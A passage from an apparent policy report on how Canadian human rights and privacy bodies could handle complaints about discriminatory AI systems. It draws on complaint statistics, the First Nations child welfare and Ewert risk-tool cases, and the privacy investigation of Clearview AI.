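The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets injured people seek evidence themselves. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

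Those rules would address Nadia's evidence problem well, but she could not use them. The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough on its own for a claim. A family whose child was seriously harmed after using a chatbot might benefit from the directive, although that harm would usually fall outside the Canadian Human Rights Act. Someone refused a loan in Europe would rely instead on equality law. In the fields that law covers, once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the respondent must disprove it.

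## What happened to federal complaints in 2025, and the dispute over screening

Nadia's complaint would join a long queue. In 2025 the Canadian Human Rights Commission received over 4,600 inquiries and potential complaints and accepted over 960 complaints, both five-year highs, but made only 629 final decisions. The Commission counted over 1,360 open accepted complaints in January and over 2,190 in December. At the 2025 pace, it would need about three and a half years to decide those complaints, even if nobody filed another.

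The published totals do not add up. The Commission began with 1,360 complaints, accepted 960 and decided 629, which should leave about 1,690, but it reports 500 more than that. The gap for inquiries is larger. The Commission began with 2,600, received 4,600 and closed about 4,700, which should leave 2,500, but it reports over 3,790. The Commission doesn't explain either gap. Reopened files or a change in counting might be responsible, but that is a guess. Either way, the queue grew, because the Commission accepted at least 330 more complaints than it decided. At 629 decisions a year, even 1,690 complaints would take 2.7 years to clear.

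### How the Commission's 629 decisions divide

The Commission publishes separate figures for complaints that cite race, colour, or national or ethnic origin, as Nadia's would. Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for all other complaints.

| Outcome | All complaints | Race, colour or origin | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 205 (33%) | 97 (36%) | 108 (30%) |
| Ended at a preliminary stage | 264 (42%) | 96 (35%) | 168 (47%) |
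| Dismissed | 48 (8%) | 21 (8%) | 27 (8%) |
| Referred to the Tribunal | 112 (18%) | 58 (21%) | 54 (15%) |
| Total | 629 | 272 | 357 |

Of the 160 complaints that the Commission either dismissed or referred, 112 (70%) went to the Tribunal, so a complaint that reaches that decision has a good chance of a hearing. The overall referral rate of 18% understates that chance because it also counts the third of complaints that settled and did not need a hearing.

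Most losses come earlier, at the preliminary stage, where more than five times as many complaints ended as were dismissed. These complaints presumably ended on the section 41 grounds, but the Commission gives no breakdown. If they are counted and settlements are left out, only 112 of 424 complaints (26%) reached the Tribunal. AI complaints may be especially likely to end at this stage because of the one-year limit and the overlap with privacy law.

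About 13% of the complaints accepted in 2025, or roughly 125, concerned banking and finance. The Tribunal received seven new complaints against the financial industry that year. The two figures cover different groups of complaints, because most of those referred in 2025 were filed years earlier, but a bank's chance of facing a Tribunal hearing in a given year is clearly small.

### Delay and representation after referral

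Complaints are on average more than two and a half years old when the Commission refers them, according to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). At the end of 2025, complaints at the Tribunal had been there for an average of two years and two months. Together, these averages suggest that a typical open case was well over four years old, though the sum is rough because they cover different groups of complaints.

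The Tribunal's part of the delay is shrinking. The average age of its cases fell by four months during 2025, and for the first time in its history it has all its members, with no cases waiting for a member. It decided a complaint by Kenneth Molyneaux, a chef at the National Arts Centre, less than a year after receiving it.

The Tribunal received 112 complaints in 2025 and closed 112, which left 252 open. The parties settled 71 of the closed complaints, 55 of them in mediation. Only 17 closed after a final decision. The other 24 ended because the complainant withdrew or abandoned the case, or because the Tribunal dismissed it for abuse of process. Once the parties agreed to mediate, they waited an average of 43 days for a session. Hearings took 192 days across 41 cases, an average of just under five days per case.

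Among the complaints referred in 2025, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal found that 98% of respondents had a legal representative, while 53% of complainants did not. The Commission participated fully in only 10 of the 112 new cases (9%), compared with 37 (39%) the year before. It only observed case management calls in 21 cases and took no part in the other 81 (72%). These figures mean that at least a quarter of complainants had neither a legal representative nor the Commission taking part in their case.

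The Canadian Human Rights Commission gives a more favourable figure, reporting that it represented the public interest in 138 of 257 complaints at the Tribunal during 2025. Both figures can be right, because the Commission's includes older cases from when it participated more often. The figure for new cases is more relevant to someone filing now.

The Commission also reports that it took part in half of the race-based complaints it referred in 2025, or about 29. The Tribunal counted 31 new cases with full or limited Commission participation. If the two bodies count the same way, nearly all of the Commission's new involvement was in race-based cases. That would help Nadia, but not a disabled applicant rejected by hiring software.

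### The case against screening

Official criticism of the two-stage model goes back at least to the 1990s. David Rattray (1998), then Assistant Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that Parliament had created the Commission and the Tribunal to resolve complaints quickly, impartially and expertly. His office's audit had found the resulting approach "cumbersome, time-consuming and expensive". The two bodies had received about $175 million since 1987 for handling complaints and promoting human rights.

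Two years later, a review panel chaired by Gérard La Forest, a retired Supreme Court judge, recommended letting complainants file directly with the Tribunal, with publicly funded legal help (*Promoting Equality*, 2000). Parliament never made the change.

The issue returned in 2023, after the federal Treasury Board Secretariat found evidence of racial discrimination within the Commission. A Senate inquiry followed, and its report, the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Anti-Black racism, sexism and systemic discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Commission*, described "a crisis of confidence in the federal human rights system". The Senate of Canada's *Senate report on anti-Black racism in Canada's human rights watchdog* lists reforms including a shift to direct access and raising the $20,000 ceiling for pain and suffering. The Commission replied that it supported modernizing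 the Act.

Critics mainly object that screening takes too long and that it keeps people with good cases, particularly about racism, from being heard. The 2025 figures support the first objection much better than the second. The Commission has referred race-based complaints at a higher rate than others every year since 2020, which it attributes to changes in how it assesses evidence and trains staff. But referral rates can't show whether the right complaints went forward. To find that out, someone independent would have to reread a sample of the files the Commission closed, including those closed at the preliminary stage.

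The delay is harder to defend. Direct access would remove the wait for a referral, but much of the work would move to the Tribunal. If the 960 complaints accepted in 2025 had gone directly to the Tribunal, its intake would have been more than eight times as large. The Tribunal had ten full-time and seven part-time members at the end of that year. It would need many more, and would also have to screen out complaints that are late or outside its jurisdiction.

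British Columbia has tried both systems, and its experience suggests that neither will lead to a hearing decision for many complaints. Under a commission, hearings decided 3.2% of the complaints closed in 1996–97 and 2.3% in 2001–02. Under direct access, the share was 7% in 2006–07 but had fallen to 1% by 2021–22. The commission also appears to have been better at clearing its caseload, although its closures included a backlog inherited from an earlier body, which makes the comparison less reliable.

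Funding also complicates the comparison. In 1997 the province's commission had a budget of about $5.1 million for 1,047 new cases, or $4,850 each. In 2022 the tribunal had about $3.9 million for 3,192 cases, or $1,210 each, without adjusting for inflation. Either model would probably have struggled on a quarter of the money per case.

### What complainants get from the Commission

Defenders of the two-stage model argue that it gives people a free investigation, help with an early settlement and an advocate for the public interest, all of which they would otherwise have to find for themselves. The investigation matters most for AI, because the bank or its vendor holds the records that Nadia needs. But the Commission's 2025 figures do not show how many complaints it investigated, how long investigators spent on them or what evidence they obtained. It is therefore hard to tell how often complainants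 receive the benefit of an investigation, which is the best justification for the wait.

Settlement is easier to assess. The Commission's 205 settlements outnumber the Tribunal's 71, and some also affected people other than the complainant. Organisations agreed to revise parental leave policies, train front-line staff and make websites work with screen readers. The website changes show that a complaint can lead to a software fix without a hearing. A settlement about a bank's biased model might similarly require the bank to retest it, if the complainant knows to ask.

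Mediation does not require a separate commission, however. The Canadian Human Rights Commission (2026) reports that 61% of its mediations led to a settlement in 2024–25. The Tribunal's rate for 2025 was 56%, even though its cases had all failed to settle earlier. A direct-access tribunal with enough mediators could presumably settle many of the same disputes. The Commission's advantage would be settling them sooner, but it does not publish the average time to settlement.

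Public-interest advocacy is a weaker argument for the model now that the Commission participates fully in so few new cases. The Tribunal has also limited what the Commission can do when it does take part. Sargeant, a Black prisoner, alleged discrimination at Matsqui Institution, a federal prison. The Commission supported him and asked for remedies for systemic discrimination across the prison system. According to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's summary of its 2025 ruling, it struck out the parts that went beyond his own complaints, including proposed remedies on gang labelling and segregation. It allowed the Commission to use background information about anti-Black racism as context but not to add new allegations.

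The same ruling barred both of them from using reports by the Senate's human rights committee as evidence, because parliamentary privilege protects those reports. So Nadia probably could not rely on that committee's work on AI. She would need to prove any general point about biased models through her own experts or the Commission's.

Other rulings that year followed the same approach. The Tribunal refused to let an organisation of Indigenous police chiefs call more than five expert witnesses, finding that two more would only repeat the others' evidence. Five would be enough for most AI complaints. A stricter rule requires people who allege systemic discrimination to specify who was harmed, when, where and how. Nadia can give these details about herself, but she can't name the other applicants the model rejected until the bank discloses its records.

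### AI complaints so far

No complaint about an AI system appears to have been decided under the Canadian Human Rights Act. In August 2026, three contributors from a law firm wrote in HR Law Canada's *Human rights law already covers AI-assisted HR decisions* that Canadian courts had not yet directly addressed AI discrimination in employment. A commentator in Canadian HR Reporter's *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook* had also seen no lawsuits in Canada over biased hiring software.

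Some complaints about AI systems may exist without the public knowing. The Commission publishes its complaint figures by ground, province and sector, so a complaint about a lending model would count as a banking complaint. If it settled confidentially, there would be no decision to find.

The closest court decisions concern immigration officers who used software to help process applications. According to HR Law Canada, the Federal Court has held that using AI does not in itself make a decision unreasonable. In *Raja v. Canada* (2023), the court required specific evidence of a flaw, even if software had greatly reduced the time an officer spent on the file. A discrimination complaint raises a different legal question, and an orderly decision can still discriminate. But Nadia would also need specific evidence about her own case.

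A Tribunal decision from 2025 gives a better idea of what she might win. Joshua Dorais applied to rejoin the Canadian Armed Forces as a nurse, and the military refused him under its medical standard because of a history that included post-traumatic stress disorder. The Tribunal accepted the standard but found that the military had not assessed him fairly. It awarded him $13,000 and ordered the military to update guidelines that did not adequately consider the disorder, if it had not already done so. An equivalent order in an AI case would let the bank keep automated lending but require it to correct how the model treats a short Canadian credit history.

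### The Commission's capacity for AI cases

The Commission has said more about preventing harm from AI than about investigating it. Law Times' *Ontario Human Rights Commission 2024–25 annual report touches upon AI impact assessments* reports that the Commission contributed to an Ontario tool, released in November 2024, for assessing the human rights impact of AI systems. In 2025, the Commission's Accessibility Commissioner raised AI in meetings with federal departments and regulated companies.

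In February 2026, the Canadian Human Rights Commission told the United Nations that Canada lacked a specific framework for AI "oversight, accountability, access to justice and remedy" (*Full submission to the Human Rights Committee*, 2026). In its June statement, the Commission called for human rights impact assessments before anyone deploys AI in areas such as employment, housing and policing. It argued that Canada could not rely only on finding harm once systems were in use. That is sensible, but a complaint process deals with the harm that such assessments fail to prevent.

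In its plan for 2026–27, the Canadian Human Rights Commission (2026) discusses AI as a tool for its own operations, with guidelines and training to help employees use it. The plan doesn't mention investigators who can examine a respondent's model. The number of full-time positions for complaints is due to fall from 96 to 85, and spending on complaints from $14.0 million to $12.5 million. Those employees also handle pay equity and accessibility disputes. The Commission lists delay as one of its main risks and hopes that a better complaint form, new software and reorganisation will help. They may, but complaints are rising while the number of staff is due to fall.

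Investigators could use some technical tests that already exist. MacDonald points to a national standard on accessible and equitable AI, published in December 2025, under which employers should check that hiring tools perform equitably across disability groups. An investigator could ask an employer for the results of that check and look further if it has none. Someone would still have to judge whether the employer had done the check properly, and the standard is less help with a complaint about national origin.

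The delay is particularly damaging when the evidence is a model. If the vendor updates its credit model every three months, it will have released about ten newer versions by the time an average complaint reaches the Tribunal. The bank can then argue that the fault in the version it used to refuse Nadia is gone, so an order to correct the current version may require a new analysis. The Commission could reduce this problem by collecting the logs and a working copy of the model within weeks of accepting the complaint, before deciding whether to refer it. It already plans to prioritize complaints that involve vulnerable people, public policy or possible systemic remedies, and a complaint about a widely used lending model should qualify.

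One faulty model could also produce many complaints at once. In the worked example, the bank refused 580 of the 1,000 applicants of foreign origin. If all 580 complained, their complaints would equal about 60% of those the Commission accepted in 2025 and 92% of the final decisions it made. If a vendor supplied the model to ten such banks, the complaints could overwhelm the Commission.

Here the two-stage process has an advantage over direct access, at least on paper. Section 40 of the Act lets the Commission deal with complaints together if they concern the same respondent and raise substantially the same issues, and ask the Tribunal for a single inquiry. One technical investigation could then serve all 580 people, whereas separate tribunal cases might each require an expert. But the Commission would first have to notice that the complaints share a cause, and perhaps no complainant would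 mention a model.

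## Two challenges to government formulas: child welfare funding and prison risk scores

One complaint can deal with a formula that affects thousands of people. In *First Nations Child and Family Caring Society v. Canada*, two organisations used the two-stage model to challenge how the federal government funded child welfare on First Nations reserves. In *Ewert v. Canada*, a prisoner went through the ordinary courts to challenge the scores that the federal prison service used to estimate how dangerous he was.

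An official could work out a child welfare agency's budget with a calculator, and the prison service used psychological checklists and statistical scoring guides, so neither case involved machine learning. Both cases still raise problems that Nadia would have with her bank. In each, an institution applied one standard calculation to a large group of people, the calculation rested on assumptions that might not fit them, and the institution held much of the evidence. But the funding formula was written out in the department's manual, whereas Nadia would first have to find out how the credit model works.

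### How the funding formula caused harm

Provincial child welfare law applies on reserves, but the federal department for Indigenous affairs pays for the services, mostly by funding agencies run by First Nations. The department's stated aim was to provide services reasonably comparable to those other residents of the province received.

Under its main formula, Directive 20-1, the department reimbursed the actual cost of keeping a child in a foster home, group home or institution, but agencies had to pay for staff, offices, legal fees and help for families whose children were still at home from a fixed operations budget. *2016 CHRT 2* (2016), the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's main decision in the case, sets out how the department calculated that budget for a large agency: $143,158.84 for the agency itself, $10,713.59 for each First Nation it served and $726.91 for each child living on reserve,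 with additions for remoteness.

An agency serving one First Nation with 1,000 children, with no addition for remoteness, would therefore receive about $881,000 a year. The amounts were based on the assumption that 6% of children were in care, or 60 in this example, and that an agency needed one child care worker and one family support worker for every 20 of them, or three of each. But the Auditor General of Canada found in 2008 that the share of children in care ranged from 0 to 28% in the five provinces examined. At 28%, the same agency would have 280 children in care and need 14 of each kind of worker by the formula's ratio, but its operations budget would still be about $881,000.

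An agency that had spent its operations budget could not pay for counselling to keep a family together, but if it took the child into care, the department would cover the cost. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal found that this gave agencies an incentive to remove children from their homes, and that removal was often the only way to get them services.

Small agencies also received less fixed funding, or none. The fixed payment of $143,159 halved if the number of children fell from 801 to 800, and disappeared at 250. The department had not significantly updated the amounts since the mid-1990s, although prices rose by about 21% over the following ten years.

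From 2007 the department moved some provinces to a new formula with separate money for prevention. The new formula kept the assumption about children in care (raised to 7% in Manitoba) and did not adjust budgets for inflation. In Alberta, the department still calculated budgets from 2006 salaries in 2014. When the Tribunal's hearing ended that year, the old formula still applied in three provinces and Yukon.

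The department had a reasonable argument for a fixed percentage. It gave agencies a predictable budget and let them reduce the number of children in care without losing money. But that argument does not explain why the department kept the same percentage for communities with very different needs or let inflation erode the budgets.

### A three-year dispute about comparison

The First Nations Child and Family Caring Society, a non-profit organisation, and the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations nationally, complained to the Commission on 26 February 2007, alleging discrimination on the grounds of race and national or ethnic origin. According to the Caring Society's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, written for a later appeal, the Attorney General of Canada asked the Commission not to deal with the complaint, arguing that funding was not a "service" under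 the Act and that a comparison between federal and provincial funding could not prove discrimination. An assessor rejected the argument, and on 30 September 2008 the Commission decided to ask for an inquiry. The Tribunal dates the referral to 14 October.

The Commission therefore took less than 20 months. In the Caring Society's account, it assessed the government's objections rather than fully investigating the funding. This was probably sensible, because detailed studies of the formula already existed and the two sides disagreed mainly about the law.

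The government challenged the referral in the Federal Court, which put the challenge on hold until the Tribunal had finished. In December 2009 the government made the same two arguments to the Tribunal, and in March 2011 the Tribunal dismissed the complaint. It reasoned that a complainant can show worse treatment only by pointing to someone else who receives the same service from the same provider. The federal government provided child welfare only to First Nations, so there was nobody to compare them with.

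On that reasoning, a government could avoid a finding of unequal treatment by giving one ethnic group a poor service and everyone else none. The Federal Court set the decision aside in April 2012, holding that the Act does not always require such a comparison group and that the Tribunal should have considered the provincial standards the government itself had chosen as its benchmark. The Tribunal began its hearing on 25 February 2013, and the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in March, according to a timeline in the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *CHRC applauds historic decision in the First Nations child welfare case*. The preliminary dispute had lasted more than three years.

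The ruling matters for AI systems that an institution uses on only one group. If a department ran a fraud model only on refugees, it could not defeat a complaint just by arguing that it had no scores for anyone else to compare.

### The evidence of discrimination

Much of the evidence came from studies that the department commissioned or took part in. In 2000, a joint review by the department and the Assembly of First Nations found that average spending per child in care was 22% below the provincial average. Follow-up studies in 2004 and 2005 examined 12 agencies in detail and surveyed 93, of which 35 replied. They found that Indigenous children were more than twice as likely as other children to be placed outside the home, and that the cases typically involved neglect linked to poverty, poor housing and substance abuse.

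The placement rates did not prove that the formula was at fault, since families in poverty might need more help under any formula. A comparison within the department's own spending was stronger evidence. In parts of Alberta and British Columbia, the department paid the province to serve reserves directly. It covered Alberta's actual operating costs, and its agreements with both provinces allowed for inflation. First Nations agencies in the same provinces received a formula budget without these adjustments. Comparing what the same department paid for the same kind of work avoided much of the difficulty of finding similar families.

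Internal documents showed that officials knew about the problem. In a departmental fact sheet from October 2006, they acknowledged that the funding encouraged agencies to remove children from their parents, and that the number of First Nations children in care had risen by 64% in eight years. An internal presentation described the system as "BROKEN". Another presentation, from August 2012, estimated that extending an improved formula to every region would cost $108 million.

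The department argued that the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal should give the studies and documents little weight, partly because many of their authors had not testified. The Tribunal disagreed because the department had relied on the studies when it designed the new formula, it had publicly accepted the Auditor General's recommendations, and several people who wrote the follow-up studies had testified. The department also argued that nobody had shown that different funding would improve outcomes for children. The Tribunal answered that complainants must prove an adverse impact but need not prove that a particular reform would work.

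Nadia could use the same kinds of evidence. If her bank's staff had warned managers that the model penalised newcomers, their emails might be as useful as an expert's analysis. But the link to ethnic origin would be harder for her to prove, because a bank uses its credit model on everyone. The funding programme served only First Nations people, so the Tribunal had little difficulty finding that race or origin was a factor in the harm. Nadia's bank would also almost certainly plead a justification under the Act, which the department did not do.

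### More than 100,000 undisclosed documents

The department had agreed to disclose its relevant documents before the hearing and had confirmed that it had done so, but it had known since the summer of 2012 about relevant documents that it had not handed over. These came to light after the Caring Society made a request under the Access to Information Act, which lets people ask for federal institutions' records. Shortly before the third week of hearings, the department told the Tribunal that it had found more than 50,000 further documents and an unspecified number of emails.

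The Tribunal cancelled the June 2013 hearing dates and gave the department until 31 August to finish disclosing documents. Meanwhile, it heard a separate allegation that the government had retaliated against the complainants, which it later upheld in part. The department disclosed more than 100,000 additional documents but did not finish until August 2014 because it claimed some were cabinet secrets.

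The Caring Society then wanted to use any of the new documents as proof of their contents, without calling the people who wrote or received them. The Tribunal did not admit the whole collection, but it let parties use documents without calling a witness just to show they were genuine. Parties had to identify the passages they relied on and explain their relevance. A similar approach would suit a large export of model logs, because the complainant would not have to call an engineer to authenticate each file.

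The complainants found out about these documents through a law that applies to government records, not through the two-stage process. That law does not cover a private bank, so if Nadia's bank wrongly told the Tribunal that its disclosure was complete, she might never find out.

### The Commission's part in the case

The Commission contributed more after the referral than before it. It asked the Federal Court to overturn the Tribunal's dismissal of the complaint. It represented the public interest throughout the hearing, which lasted 72 days between February 2013 and October 2014. It helped establish which documents were in evidence and joined the complainants in asking for immediate relief and long-term reform. The Commission was still a party, with its own lawyers, when the dispute returned to court in 2019.

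Someone complaining about an AI system would need that kind of help, but the Commission now rarely gives it. The complainants also had unusual expertise and legal support. The Caring Society's executive director, Cindy Blackstock, had helped write the follow-up studies and testified about them, and a commercial law firm represented the society on appeal.

### A systemic remedy in practice

On 26 January 2016, almost nine years after the complaint, the Tribunal found that the government had discriminated. It ordered the department to stop discriminating and to reform the whole programme. It also kept jurisdiction so that the parties could return if they disagreed about the reform.

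The order also covered Jordan's Principle, under which the government that first receives a request for a service for a First Nations child must pay for it and settle any dispute about the cost afterwards. The principle is named after Jordan River Anderson, a boy from Norway House Cree Nation who died in hospital in 2005 at age five. Doctors had cleared him to go home, but Canada and Manitoba could not agree on who should pay for his care there. The federal health department later set aside $11 million for such cases but never spent any of it. One official said the cases either did not meet the criteria or were resolved without the fund. The Tribunal concluded that officials had defined the principle so narrowly that no case could qualify. Similarly, an auditor might be suspicious of an AI system that is supposed to flag people for help but never flags anyone.

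More than three and a half years after the Tribunal's decision, the parties were still arguing about whether a funding formula matched the needs of the people it covered. In October 2019, a federal official swore that Canada had implemented the Tribunal's systemic remedies or was implementing them. The same week, Nishnawbe Aski Nation, which represents First Nations in northern Ontario, asked the Tribunal to find that Canada had not complied. It objected to a formula that added 10% for remoteness. It wanted the government to use estimates of the actual costs of remoteness, which consultants had developed in reports filed with the Tribunal between 2017 and 2019.

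In September 2019 the Tribunal ordered Canada to pay $40,000 in compensation, the most that the Act's two ceilings together allow, to each First Nations child whom the system had unnecessarily removed from home. Many parents and grandparents also qualified, as did people whom the government had wrongly denied services. The government challenged the order in Federal Court and lost in 2021.

By then, class actions in the Federal Court were seeking compensation for an overlapping group. The government and the other parties agreed on a $20 billion settlement, but the Tribunal refused to endorse it in 2022 because some people would have received less than the Tribunal had ordered, or nothing. The parties increased the settlement to about $23.3 billion, and both the Tribunal and the Federal Court approved it in 2023. The ceilings on individual compensation are low, but the total was still very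 large because the Tribunal applied them to everyone harmed. Its order also set a minimum for each person it covered, which the settlement had to meet.

A bank could face similar liability on a smaller scale. If the Tribunal awarded even $5,000 to each of the 580 applicants of foreign origin in the worked example, the bank would owe $2.9 million. The Tribunal would first have to accept that the complaint covered them and that the model had harmed them. Harm would be harder to establish than in the child welfare case, because some of the 580 would have been refused a loan under any reasonable model.

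### The prison service's risk scores

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five tools that the prison service used to assess prisoners:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, designed to identify psychopathy but also used to assess the risk of reoffending;
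- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which assess the risk of violent reoffending;
- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending;
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending and is used in planning treatment.

These tools convert facts or clinical judgements about a prisoner into a score. Their developers check how the scores relate to the behaviour of earlier offenders, and the data on those offenders serves much the same purpose as training data. The trial judge found that the prison service considered some of these scores when deciding Ewert's security level, his requests for temporary absences and whether to recommend parole.

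Ewert argued that the developers had created and tested the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were more likely than not to have some degree of "cross-cultural variance", meaning that their accuracy depends on the cultural background of the person assessed. But Hart could not say whether the effect was small enough to tolerate or profound.

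Suppose a tool labels 100 non-Indigenous and 100 Indigenous prisoners as high-risk, and after release 50 of the first group reoffend but only 30 of the second. The same label then overstates the danger from Indigenous prisoners. A researcher can discover this only by comparing scores with later behaviour separately for each group. Even then the data are incomplete, because no one can observe how prisoners who stay in prison would have behaved outside. Lenders have a similar problem, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

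The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help. A 2013 study also suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small.

### Why the missing research mattered

Ewert won because of a law specific to prisons. The Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this only meant keeping proper records. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven votes to two, that the duty also covers test scores. The government had defended the tests as objective because researchers could validate them scientifically. The court thought this was all the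 more reason to require the prison service to make sure they were accurate.

The appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools probably gave false results. The Supreme Court considered this the wrong test. Ewert had to prove only that the prison service had failed to take reasonable steps, not that the scores were wrong. The service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had checked some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners. Research on the five tools would have been difficult but feasible, and the service had not done any. The court added that the Act also requires prison policies to respect cultural differences, which made the inaction harder to excuse.

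To keep using the tools, the prison service had to at least study whether their accuracy differed for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used the tools or stop using them. This duty to validate a tool for the people it is used on would be very useful in AI cases. A deployer that had never tested its model on a group could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had proved the model was biased against that group.

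The two dissenting judges read the duty more narrowly. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Case in Brief*, says Justice Malcolm Rowe took "information" to mean biographical or factual data, such as whether a prisoner had been in a fight. On that view, the prison service only had to record the scores correctly, and Ewert should have asked the courts to review specific decisions about him.

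All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. Under section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects liberty and security of the person, he argued that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary. He had to show that this use had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending, but Hart's evidence left open the possibility that the tools still worked fairly well. Under section 15, which guarantees equality, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners or led to harsher treatment. He had proved only a risk that the tools were less accurate for these prisoners.

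The same gap in the research therefore helped his claim under the prison statute but led to the failure of his Charter claim. The Canadian Human Rights Act is closer to the Charter in this respect, because a complainant must prove an adverse impact and has no general right to demand that a deployer validate its model. If Nadia could show only that nobody had tested the model on immigrants, she would probably lose. The lack of testing would help her mainly once the bank had to justify the model.

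### What the declaration changed

The Supreme Court declared that the prison service had breached its duty. The declaration settled what the law required, but it did not invalidate any decision about Ewert's parole or security level, each of which he would have to challenge separately. The trial judge had temporarily barred the service from using the scores on Ewert and planned a wider ban until the service had done a study. The Supreme Court did not restore the temporary ban, and said that Ewert would have to start new proceedings for any further remedy. It set no deadline for the research and did not keep the case open to check that the service did it.

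Ewert had first complained through the prison grievance system in April 2000. The service closed his grievance in June 2005 and told him it was reviewing its tools. Federal courts dismissed his first legal challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was under way. By his trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had completed it. The promised review had helped delay a trial for years, and the same could happen in any system that makes people wait for an internal review before they can go to a judge.

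| | Caring Society | Ewert |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | February 2007 | April 2000 |
| Main ruling | January 2016 | June 2018 |
| Time between them | 8 years 11 months | 18 years 2 months |
| Main evidence | Official studies, funding records and internal documents | Expert testimony and the absence of validation research |
| What the claimants had to prove | The formula harmed First Nations people | The prison service had not taken reasonable steps to check the tools |
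| Result | Order to reform the programme, continued supervision and later compensation | Declaration that the service broke the law |

The two-stage model produced a much stronger remedy in about half the time, but the model explains only part of the difference. The child welfare complainants had strong studies before they filed, while Ewert was a prisoner challenging an institution that had not done the research. The Commission stage took less than a fifth of the total time, so filing directly with the Tribunal would not have saved many years. Most of the delay came from the government's legal objections, the Tribunal's mistaken dismissal and the late disclosure, all of which could also happen when complainants file directly.

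The Commission took part in Ewert's case only as an intervener, an outside organisation that the court allows to present arguments. Hill and Wolfe, lawyers for another intervener, observe in their article *Ewert v. Canada* that the prison system is so opaque that outsiders learn about this kind of decision only through such cases. A human rights investigation could in principle have examined the system earlier. With the prison service's records of scores, releases and reoffending, the Commission's own expert might have measured the effect that Hart could not estimate. If the tools did exaggerate the risk from Indigenous prisoners, that analysis would have provided the proof of harm that Ewert's equality claim lacked.

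## Privacy investigations of Clearview AI and OpenAI: findings without orders

No human rights investigator appears to have published findings about an AI company in Canada, but the country's privacy commissioners have, after investigating the face-search company Clearview AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok chatbot. The federal Privacy Commissioner cannot make orders and has no tribunal to refer cases to, so these cases show fairly well what an investigation achieves by itself.

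### The Privacy Commissioner's powers

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) governs how private companies collect, use and disclose personal information. Anyone can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can also initiate a complaint if there are reasonable grounds to investigate. Nadia could complain under PIPEDA too, because it applies to banks. The Commissioner would examine whether the bank had valid consent to use her data and used it for an appropriate purpose. Under the Commissioner's guidance, profiling that leads to unlawful discrimination is inappropriate, so a privacy complaint could overlap with her discrimination complaint.

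The Commissioner has stronger powers to obtain evidence than a human rights investigator. PIPEDA allows the Commissioner to summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and compel a company to produce records, much as a superior court can. The Commissioner can also enter business premises without a warrant, which a human rights investigator needs.

But once the investigation ends, the Commissioner can do much less. PIPEDA calls for a report within a year, in which the Commissioner can only make recommendations. The law firm Blakes describes the Commissioner as largely an ombudsman. A June 2026 bill would move this work to a new regulator that can make orders. If a company rejects the recommendations, the complainant or the Commissioner can apply to the Federal Court, generally within a year of the report. The court can order the company to change its practices and award damages to the complainant.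 But it considers the case afresh, without deferring to the Commissioner's findings, so the applicant has to prove the breach again.

A referral is enough to bring a discrimination complaint before the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, but under PIPEDA somebody has to start a court case. An individual who starts one and loses may have to pay some of the company's legal costs, which is not a risk at the Tribunal.

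The Commissioner's case against Facebook, now eight years old, began with a 2018 complaint about a quiz app that collected data on its users and their friends. Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that intervened in the case. The Commissioner took Facebook to court in 2020 and lost in 2023. The judge found an "evidentiary vacuum" and noted that the Commissioner had not used the power to compel evidence from the company.

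The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in September 2024. It then suspended its own ruling while Facebook appealed, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's file for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The Supreme Court heard the case in March 2026 and had not decided it by September 2026.

The Commissioner started a similar case in August 2026. The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (2026) reports that the Commissioner asked the Federal Court to make Google remove certain search results, a year after Google received a recommendation to do so.

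### How Clearview AI's face search worked

Clearview AI, based in New York, sold a search engine for faces. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes how the company's software copied photographs from public web pages, including social media, stored them in a database and converted each face into a biometric array, a set of numbers that represents the face's features. When a customer uploaded a photograph of a stranger, the system calculated an array for that face, looked for similar ones and returned the matching photographs with links to their sources. A police officer could often use these to find the person's name. The people in the photographs were not Clearview's customers, and most had probably never heard of the company, so they had little chance of complaining.

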